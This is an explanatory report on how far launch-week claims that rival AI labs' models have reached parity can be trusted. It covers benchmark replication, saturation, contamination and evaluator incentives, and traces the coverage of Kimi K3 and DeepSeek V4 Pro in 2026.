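# How reliable are launch-week claims that rival AI labs have reached parity?

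## What a parity claim says and what would make it reliable

A parity claim is a statement that one AI lab's model is about as capable as a rival's, overall or in a named domain such as coding. Developers, journalists and analysts make many of these claims in launch week, roughly the first seven days after a company announces a model, when most of the evidence comes from the company itself and a few fast leaderboards. Later testing supports some claims and weakens others. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results in which its model V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months old.

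CAISI also re-ran one of the tests in DeepSeek's report and got the same result, but the two had mostly used different tests.

### How testing works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, one of the most widely used, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The evaluator puts each question in a short prompt that tells the model how to format its answer, and a program picks out the letter the model chose. The score is the percentage of correct answers, usually averaged over several runs. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, reports that one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% as testers varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). With so few questions, those differences were not statistically significant, so a two-point gap between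 two models on GPQA-Diamond is weak evidence that either is better.

Many newer benchmarks ask the model to complete a task rather than answer a question. On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a software repository and a description of a problem, works through many steps to fix it, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of automatic checks. To do this, the model needs a harness, which many evaluators call a "scaffold". This is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts, retries and limits. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11%, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%.

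Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including choosing the harness and wording the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators also choose the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers and that developers label with words like "high", "xhigh" and "max". They also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). CAISI allows a million weighted tokens on two of its agentic tests and half a million on SWE-bench Verified, and a model that needs more fails the task. A score therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, so two honest evaluators can publish different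 numbers for the same model.

Benchmarks also become saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, five models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored between 97% and 100% on 30 competition mathematics problems, so they looked about equal on that test. The same five scored between 42% and 80% on PortBench, which tests models on rewriting a program in another programming language.

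The other common defect is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or answers, letting the model score well partly from memory. The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public. One example is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

How an outsider can test a model depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the evaluator has to send questions through the developer's service or a cloud company's. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to rely on the developer's service. But large new models are hard to run correctly, and evaluators who rent one from a hosting company depend on that company to do so. Epoch AI found that hosting companies cut answers short, returned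 empty ones or set lower limits than they advertised, and that they did noticeably worse with a newer model than with established ones. An early independent score for an open-weight model can therefore be too low.

Several of the best-known parity claims of 2026 compare an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones, and governments have a practical reason to care whether such claims are true. The developer of a closed model can monitor users and block misuse, but nobody can do this once a model's weights are public. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

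### Four kinds of parity claim

People use the language of parity for four different assertions, and evidence that settles one of them may barely touch the next.

The narrowest parity claim is that two models score equally on named benchmarks, which is easy to check but covers very little. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports a typical case, in which GLM-5.2 came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of engineering projects that take hours or dozens of hours.

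Equal rank on a leaderboard based on votes is a narrower claim than it sounds, because the rank averages over whatever questions voters happened to ask and whatever answers they happened to like. On the day Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where people vote on answers.

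If two models are equally useful in a domain, a company can swap one for the other in that domain and lose nothing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) made such a claim a week after GLM-5.2 came out, saying it could match the agentic capabilities of models like Opus 4.8 (their skill at carrying out long tasks on their own). Benchmark scores only partly support a claim like this, because the company also cares how often the model fails, how badly, and how much supervision it needs. Parity in one domain also doesn't establish parity in others. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, but overall similar only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

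The broadest claim is that two labs or two countries have equal standing. The same launch-day Axios article on Kimi K3 ended by describing America's lead in advanced AI as "shrinking by the month". That claim covers everything the two countries' labs have and can do, including unreleased models, but the evidence for it was one model that had been available for hours.

The two ends of this range can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A lab named North released a model, Alder, eight months ago. Today another lab, South, releases Birch and reports the first three rows of this table. An outside evaluator adds the fourth row a month later.

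| Benchmark | Alder (North) | Birch (South) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions, public | 91% | 91% |
| Competition mathematics, public | 97% | 98% |
| Repairs to well-known software, public | 76% | 75% |
| Rewriting programs, held-out | 62% | 45% |

South correctly claims equal scores on its three benchmarks, and anyone who repeats the tests will get the same result. But those scores are weak evidence that South has caught up with North. The mathematics benchmark is saturated, both models may have been trained on the software problems, and South's model, Birch, is well behind on tasks that are new to both models.

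Suppose the held-out result had also been a tie. Birch and Alder would then be equal by every available measure, but that would not show that the labs are equal. Alder is eight months old, and if North has since released something better, South has only matched an older North model. South may also have a stronger model in reserve, in which case the gap is smaller than it looks. A claim that the labs are equal needs evidence about each lab's best current model, which a comparison of two particular models cannot provide.

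### Three questions that decide reliability

*Does the score replicate when someone else runs the test?* On simple, familiar benchmarks, it usually does. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but none by more than 2.8 points. However, the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could only have detected exaggerations of roughly four to six points or more. It rules out gross inflation, but not a smaller exaggeration that would make a narrow loss look like a tie.

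For most other benchmarks, nobody has checked the reported scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in settings can produce large gaps without any cheating. Epoch AI once measured about 55% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a published score of 65%, and attributed the difference to how each side ran the test. But outsiders can seldom find out which settings a developer used. Among 180 pairings with both a developer's report and an outsider's, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to re-run the test.

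*Does the tie persist on tasks the developer did not choose?* V4 Pro passed the replication check on GPQA-Diamond but failed this one, so replication alone is not enough. A tie on one benchmark is some evidence about others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. These correlations probably overstate the evidence for parity, because two benchmarks are more likely to both rank a strong model above a weak one than to put the top three models in the same order.

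An outside evaluator's choice of tests needs as much scrutiny as a developer's, because either can create a false gap or a false tie by picking tests after seeing the results. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it tested V4 Pro, so its finding deserves more weight.

*Does the tie persist after several weeks of wider testing?* The new model's scores may rise as hosting companies fix their faults, or outsiders may find weaknesses when they try unfamiliar tasks. The measure itself can also change. In June, GLM-5.2 was a point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE. In the table that accompanies Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), dated July 16 and based on recomputed scores, GLM-5.2 scored 67.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 66.7. The two models were still nearly tied, but their order had reversed, so a headline about which was ahead would have been out of date within weeks.

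### Who supplies the evidence, and what they stand to gain

All the usual sources have a stake in the result. But their interests differ, and agreement between evaluators who would have preferred different answers is stronger evidence than one evaluator's verdict.

The developer publishes its scores on launch day, with customers and investors watching. CAISI notes that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July. Nobody can say how much of that rise came from claims about its models, but a developer has a large financial stake in such claims. It also knows better than anyone how to get good results from its own model, so its scores have some value despite its self-interest.

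Arena can rank a model on the day it launches. Its users compare two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one, and they have cast more than 10 million votes so far. Arena earns its money by selling detailed evaluations to model labs and other companies. According to The Next Web (2026), this business reached $30 million in annualized revenue within months of its start and has more than tripled since. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), so Arena is paid by companies whose models it ranks.

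Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company that runs many tests itself and publishes a composite index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. It too works within days, and The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* could already report that the company's tests largely confirmed Moonshot AI's figures. Artificial Analysis describes itself as independent, but it also sells subscriptions to AI labs. Its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) advertises a service named "AI Launch Support", which offers performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" for a launch. This business gives it reason to stay both credible and on good terms with the labs.

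CAISI takes between a week and a month to publish an assessment of a new model. Its GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on July 17, 2026, 31 days after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days after release, but it covers only cybersecurity and bases its estimate of overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Findings that Chinese models trail also suit the US Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented CAISI's results on earlier DeepSeek models partly as a matter of American national security.

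UK AISI, CAISI's partner on the Kimi K3 tests, is also a government body, and it works with companies on the safeguards of the models it tests|

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, has the job of warning of dangerous capabilities in time, which gives it a reason not to underrate open-weight models. But UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to elicit the open models' capabilities and so probably underestimates them slightly.

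Epoch AI publishes within days to weeks, runs its tests under consistent settings and lets readers inspect most of the logs. Philanthropic donors provide most of its money, but Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and investments in AI and semiconductor stocks. Its closest link to a developer is through FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. So when an OpenAI model ties with a rival's on FrontierMath, one of the two developers, OpenAI, has had access to most of the test.

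## How a parity claim formed around Kimi K3 in July 2026

Nearly all of these organizations published results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release on Thursday, July 16, 2026. Journalists and analysts wrote about the model just as quickly, so the claim can be traced almost day by day, from the developer's text to headlines that America had lost its lead.

### What Moonshot AI claimed on July 16

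Moonshot AI did not claim parity with the best American models. In the second paragraph of its launch post, the company wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did claim that K3 consistently beat the other models in its comparison, which included Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also listed as a limitation that K3 was noticeably worse to use than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

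The evidence was Moonshot's table of 35 benchmarks: 12 on agentic work, 12 on vision, eight on coding and three on knowledge and reasoning. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over Sol and 12 over Fable 5. All three counts match the table, but they give a win by a tenth of a point the same weight as a win by ten points. Five of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than one point, compared with three of Fable 5's 22 wins over K3 (they tied once).

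Moonshot ranked its own model, K3, third, though it could have cited K3's 19 wins out of 35 to argue that the model was level with Sol. Much of the coverage that followed was less cautious.

### How the claim grew between July 16 and July 18

The first qualification had disappeared by that evening, when Fortune published *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). The article reported that Moonshot had claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5. In the launch post, those words describe a single experiment, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of low-level code for graphics chips. Gordon quotes a press release, which may have been worded more loosely than the post. But Moonshot concedes in the post that K3 trails Sol overall, which contradicts any claim that K3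 substantially outperforms Sol overall.

Gordon also qualifies one statement with "if K3's performance claims hold", but a few paragraphs later calls K3 a "Mythos-level model". Mythos 5 is the model underlying Fable 5, and Anthropic restricts it to selected organizations because of its skill at cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot's table contained no cybersecurity benchmark, so it did not support that comparison.

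Meanwhile K3 had taken first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports ratings of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol, and notes that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. The result came from outside Moonshot, covered one domain, and was based on people's preferences between finished pages.

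On the same day, Axios reported that K3 "may rival" the best American systems. In one paragraph, Axios cautioned that the model had been available for only hours, that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably it worked, and that outsiders could not yet run it.

By Friday those doubts were gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by stating that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The next sentence made the much weaker claim that K3 had caught up to models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Opus 4.8 fits that description, since Fable 5 had replaced it as Anthropic's flagship in June, so matching it would still leave China close behind the United States. The article relied on two Arena rankings as evidence of K3's ability and left out Moonshot's own statement that K3 trailed. It acknowledged that OpenAI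 and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of the lead.

By that Friday, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given K3 a score of 57 on its broader composite index, placing it third. It described the model as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and Sol, which was almost exactly what Moonshot had claimed. But K3's first place at Arena was a more exciting story and spread more widely. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, cited the Arena ranking the same day in an argument against AI regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

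Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, claimed more than his company's data showed. In the Associated Press story *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, O'Brien (2026) reports his view that the release marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. Angelopoulos expected further results to keep K3 "at the top of the pack". O'Brien wrote more cautiously that K3 "appears to be catching up" to the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. He also quoted the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thought the whole response was an overreaction.

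Fortune republished O'Brien's story on Saturday under a new headline describing "an AI model just as good and half the price" (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). The article's cautious reporting was unchanged, but the headline dropped the qualification. It also left out that the half-price figure came from Bank of America analysts, who had compared K3's price with that of one model, Sol.

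A second Axios story that Saturday, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It cited only the front-end coding ranking, which was less evidence than before for nearly the same claim. It also quoted Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI, as doubting that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could explain K3's performance. The blogger thezvi reprints Ball's post in full in *On Kimi K3*. In the sentence after the one Axios used, Ball judged K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it months behind. Ball worked for a competitor, so readers might reasonably discount his estimate, but Axios reported his praise and left the estimate out.

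Analysts' estimates also became firmer as they were repeated. According to NDTV's *Kimi K3 vs OpenAI*, analysts in Washington were writing within days of the launch that America's lead had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". In the South China Morning Post, Shen (2026) opened an article with the same phrase, stated as fact and without attribution there. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's trade newsletter article, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, reused nearly the same sentence, including "a matter of weeks", but its headline gave the more precise "couple of weeks".

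Some outlets kept the qualifications. The Decoder reported at launch that K3 still trailed the two leaders, that the results were Moonshot's own, and that the company had run the model at its maximum reasoning effort. NDTV contrasted Moonshot's admission with the "matter of weeks" claim. Moonshot had put its most important qualification near the top of its post, so reporters who read the post could include it. The qualifications disappeared mostly in headlines, opening lines and follow-up stories, where writers were summarizing other people's summaries.

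### The first corrections

The earliest critics looked at what was missing from Moonshot's table. After about a day of outside testing, scaling01 pointed out that it had no long-context benchmarks (which test how well a model uses very long documents), nothing on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, no serious mathematics, and no measure of how many tokens K3 needed to reach its answers. Agentic work and vision made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks. scaling01 therefore concluded that the table could not show that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol, but that it did support the narrower claim that K3's coding was comparable to that of current American models.

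The first missing results that an outside group supplied were in mathematics. K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in Epoch AI's early results, according to The Decoder. From those results, scaling01 judged that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

The blogger thezvi attacked the reasoning in the Axios headline more directly, writing that with each strong Chinese release, someone cites one impressive benchmark and commentators immediately conclude that America's lead has gone. The post also quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He called K3 a very good model but said it was roughly where he would have expected it on the existing curve. He complained that people were drawing conclusions from "fairly saturated benchmarks" instead of trying the model on very hard problems.

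Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models, was more enthusiastic. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he called K3 "a true frontier model" and the closest that open models had come to the frontier since early 2025. Yet he too placed it third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, and some months behind the leaders. Lambert and the critic disagreed about how much K3 mattered, but neither thought it had caught up.

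On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on cybersecurity, one of the missing domains. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks that measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. K3 scored 32%, significantly below the leading American models. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on such tasks, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most severe outcome on the benchmark, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

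The two institutes also had the models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable models in the institutes' earlier tests had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

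These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary Fable 5 customer would get much less help with such tasks, so the results compare underlying ability rather than the products on sale.

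The assessment refuted Gordon's phrase "Mythos-level", at least in cybersecurity, the skill that made Mythos famous. It did not contradict Moonshot, which had published no cybersecurity scores and had conceded that K3 trailed. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then cited the assessment as showing that K3 remained behind America's leading models, without mentioning that it covered only cybersecurity.

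K3 is much weaker at attacking software than at building it, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, few of those answers would have taught it to attack software. The test results would fit equally well if Moonshot had simply put little cybersecurity material into K3's training, so outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart from scores alone.

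### What held up

Independent testing in the first week supported Moonshot's own claim. Testers ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and Sol on the broadest index, as the company had, and in some domains K3 placed higher than third. The ratings below come from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Higher is better, and ratings are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Run by | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
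|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Arena | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects (private) | Artificial Analysis | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | Artificial Analysis | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

AA-Briefcase is the most persuasive of the three because it is held out. In each task, the model receives a large collection of files and has to produce something like a spreadsheet or a presentation. On July 21, Artificial Analysis reported that K3 met 51% of the grading criteria, against 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol. K3's analysis was about as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation was clearly worse than Sol's. Opus 4.8, which Moonshot did claim K3 beat, was far behind with an overall rating of 1,347.

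So a claim that K3 matched the best American models at this kind of office work would have been nearly right, but not a claim that it did so at half the price. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. The low price in the headlines was per token, and K3 used a great many tokens. On the shorter tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only a tenth less than Sol.

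### After the weights came out

According to SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks AI hardware, Moonshot AI released K3's weights on July 27, as promised. The model card (the technical description published with the weights) has a longer benchmark table, in which Moonshot revised several of its launch scores. Some revisions weakened Moonshot's case. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5's score rose from 84.6 to 88.0, cutting K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Others helped K3. Its score on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests the use of software tools, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, moving it from three points behind Opus 4.8 to just ahead.

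The longer table also filled two of the gaps that scaling01 had pointed out. K3 had the highest score of any listed model on a long-context test, but on CritPt, a set of difficult physics problems, it scored 23.4, behind Sol at 32.3, Fable 5 at 28.6 and GPT-5.5 at 27.1. Moonshot had said that K3 consistently beat GPT-5.5. The table still had no benchmark devoted to cybersecurity or biology.

K3's scores had fallen by October because the tests had become harder. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports K3's newer results from Artificial Analysis alongside those of its successor. K3 scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, down from 57 in July, and 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 88.3% on version 2.1. Artificial Analysis changes the contents of its index over time, and the two versions of Terminal-Bench contain different tasks.

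K3's 13% shows that the test could be made much harder than the July version, on which K3 and Sol both scored between 88% and 89%. Judging whether their near-tie in July was misleading would require scores for Sol and Fable 5 on the harder version. Franzen's article instead compares K3 with newer models, K3.1 Pro (67%) and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 (64%).

### DeepSeek R1 as the earlier pattern

Many people who wrote about K3 had January 2025 in mind. That month DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that, like OpenAI's o1, worked through a problem at length before answering. The Foundation for American Innovation's early 2025 essay *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* records the belief that R1 had replicated o1 only a month after OpenAI unveiled it, seemingly at a fraction of the cost. Most experts the writer had spoken to thought China was at most six to nine months behind,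 "if at all". Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies tumbled because investors feared that more efficient models would need fewer chips, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

The parity claim was partly sound. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an October 2026 paper comparing the two launches, finds that R1 and K3 were both close to the leading models of their day on popular benchmarks. But people drew unsound conclusions from those results.

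In June 2025, thezvi published an account of why R1 had looked better than it was, and reprinted it for K3. The well-known figure of about $6 million covered only the computing cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, but commentators had compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. DeepSeek's free app showed the model's reasoning, which was new to most users and made the answers seem more impressive. R1 also looked better because it came out just before a series of American releases. In thezvi's view, it was clear within two weeks that the American labs were still ahead.

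Later in 2025, NIST announced that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, security and even cost, where R1 had most impressed people. The announcement quoted Lutnick saying that American AI "dominates", so it deserves the same caution as a developer's press release. The fear about chips is easier to check. More than a year after R1, MarketWatch reported that the largest technology companies had only increased their AI spending, which Morgan Stanley thought could pass $1 trillion in 2027.

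Lambert attributes R1's success to DeepSeek turning to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did, which briefly put it unusually close to the front. K3, by contrast, came from steady work on a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, an advantage that rivals cannot erase by adopting one new technique. K3 was also expensive by Chinese standards: Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Gordon gives DeepSeek V4's price as $0.87.

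## Checking which benchmarks the developer chose to report

A launch table can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer chooses which benchmarks and rival models to include. It can omit a domain, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity in its table for K3. It can also report saturated or contaminated benchmarks, or compare its model with a rival's older one. Readers can usually find signs of all four problems in the release material, before anyone outside the company has run a test.

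These faults matter more than false scores, which seem uncommon, judging by Epoch AI's check of GPQA-Diamond results. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example, because the choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's.

### What DeepSeek reported about V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The main table in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers 22 benchmarks and compares the model with three closed American models (Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open Chinese ones. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both. Nine of its 13 losses were by less than 2.5 points. Against GPT-5.4 it won six, lost ten and tied one.

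DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks, and that this suggested it trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". It also called the model slightly worse than the leading closed models on agentic tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* took these statements as a concession that V4 was comparable to models about half a year old.

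CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's results as putting V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only two months behind the frontier, and contrasted this with the eight-month gap it had measured itself. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. If CAISI's conversion of scores into months is sound, a reader who believed DeepSeek's text would have underestimated the gap by two to five months. V4 Pro still looked better on DeepSeek's benchmarks than on CAISI's.

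### Missing domains

The easiest check is to sort the benchmarks by subject and see what is missing. DeepSeek's table had 11 benchmarks on knowledge and reasoning, nine on agentic work and two on very long documents. Six of the 11 were competition mathematics or competitive programming. V4 Pro outscored all the listed American models on only three benchmarks, all among those six. For two of those three, the table had no score for one of the American models.

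The table did not cover cybersecurity or abstract puzzles, both of which CAISI tested. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% (estimated from a subset of the tasks), Opus 4.6 46% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 71%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. CAISI used a non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside parties may have seen it.

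Comparing a new release's benchmark table with its rivals' tables shows which omissions are unusual. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in five release reports, including those for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and kept the ones that at least two reports cited. It did this to choose benchmarks to audit for errors, but readers can use the same method to check a new release. If several rivals report a benchmark that the new table omits, the developer should be able to explain why.

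A developer may have a good reason for leaving out a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics on which the best models already score close to the maximum. The missing scores are not evidence that those models would do badly. DeepSeek explained some of its own omissions. For example, it did not test GPT-5.4 on long documents because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its queries. It also could not have reported results on CAISI's PortBench, which is private. Public hacking benchmarks were available, however, so DeepSeek could have covered cybersecurity.

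### Saturated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark is usually obvious from its scores. On the February 2026 edition of HMMT, a mathematics competition, V4 Pro and the three American models in DeepSeek's table all scored between 94% and 98%. Results are even more informative when a developer reports both an easier and a harder benchmark of the same kind. On Apex Shortlist, a set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.1%. On Apex, a harder set from the same source, V4 Pro scored 38.3% and Gemini 60.9%. To its credit, DeepSeek reported both, because the Apex Shortlist scores alone would have made the two models look equal at mathematics.

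Percentages also make gaps near the maximum look smaller than they are. The table below shows some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in its comparison. The last column gives each gap in log-odds.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 | 0.40 |
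| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 | 1.49 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 | 1.51 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under that assumption, the log-odds of success equal θ − δ. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's gives the difference in their ability.

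For GPQA-Diamond, the calculation is:

ln(0.96 / 0.04) − ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 3.18 − 2.20 = 0.98

For PortBench, it is:

ln(0.78 / 0.22) − ln(0.44 / 0.56) = 1.27 − (−0.24) = 1.51

The PortBench gap is nearly six times as large as the GPQA-Diamond gap in percentage points, but only about one and a half times as large in log-odds. The GPQA-Diamond scores of 90% and 96% make it easy to miss that V4 Pro got two and a half times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5.

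These figures are rough because they depend on a small number of errors. The gap of 0.98 on GPQA-Diamond comes from about eight errors by one model and 20 by the other, and a simple calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. When a benchmark is near its ceiling, a small gap in points could reflect almost no difference in ability or a very large one, so it is weak evidence for or against parity.

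The formula describes single tasks, but a benchmark's average score mixes easy tasks with hard ones, which shrinks the gap. CAISI avoided this by fitting its model task by task. It placed V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. That is about 2.5 in log-odds, more than any gap in the table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula but gives each benchmark its own slope, because scores respond more sharply to ability on some benchmarks than on others. So it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5.5's advantage is exactly 1.5 times as great at rewriting programs as at science questions.

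### SWE-bench Verified and contamination

DeepSeek's table gives four companies' models almost the same score on SWE-bench Verified: 80.8% for Opus 4.6, 80.6% for both V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 80.2% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only three problems. But OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, had stopped reporting scores on it two months before DeepSeek's table appeared, so the close scores may be weaker evidence of parity in software engineering than they seem.

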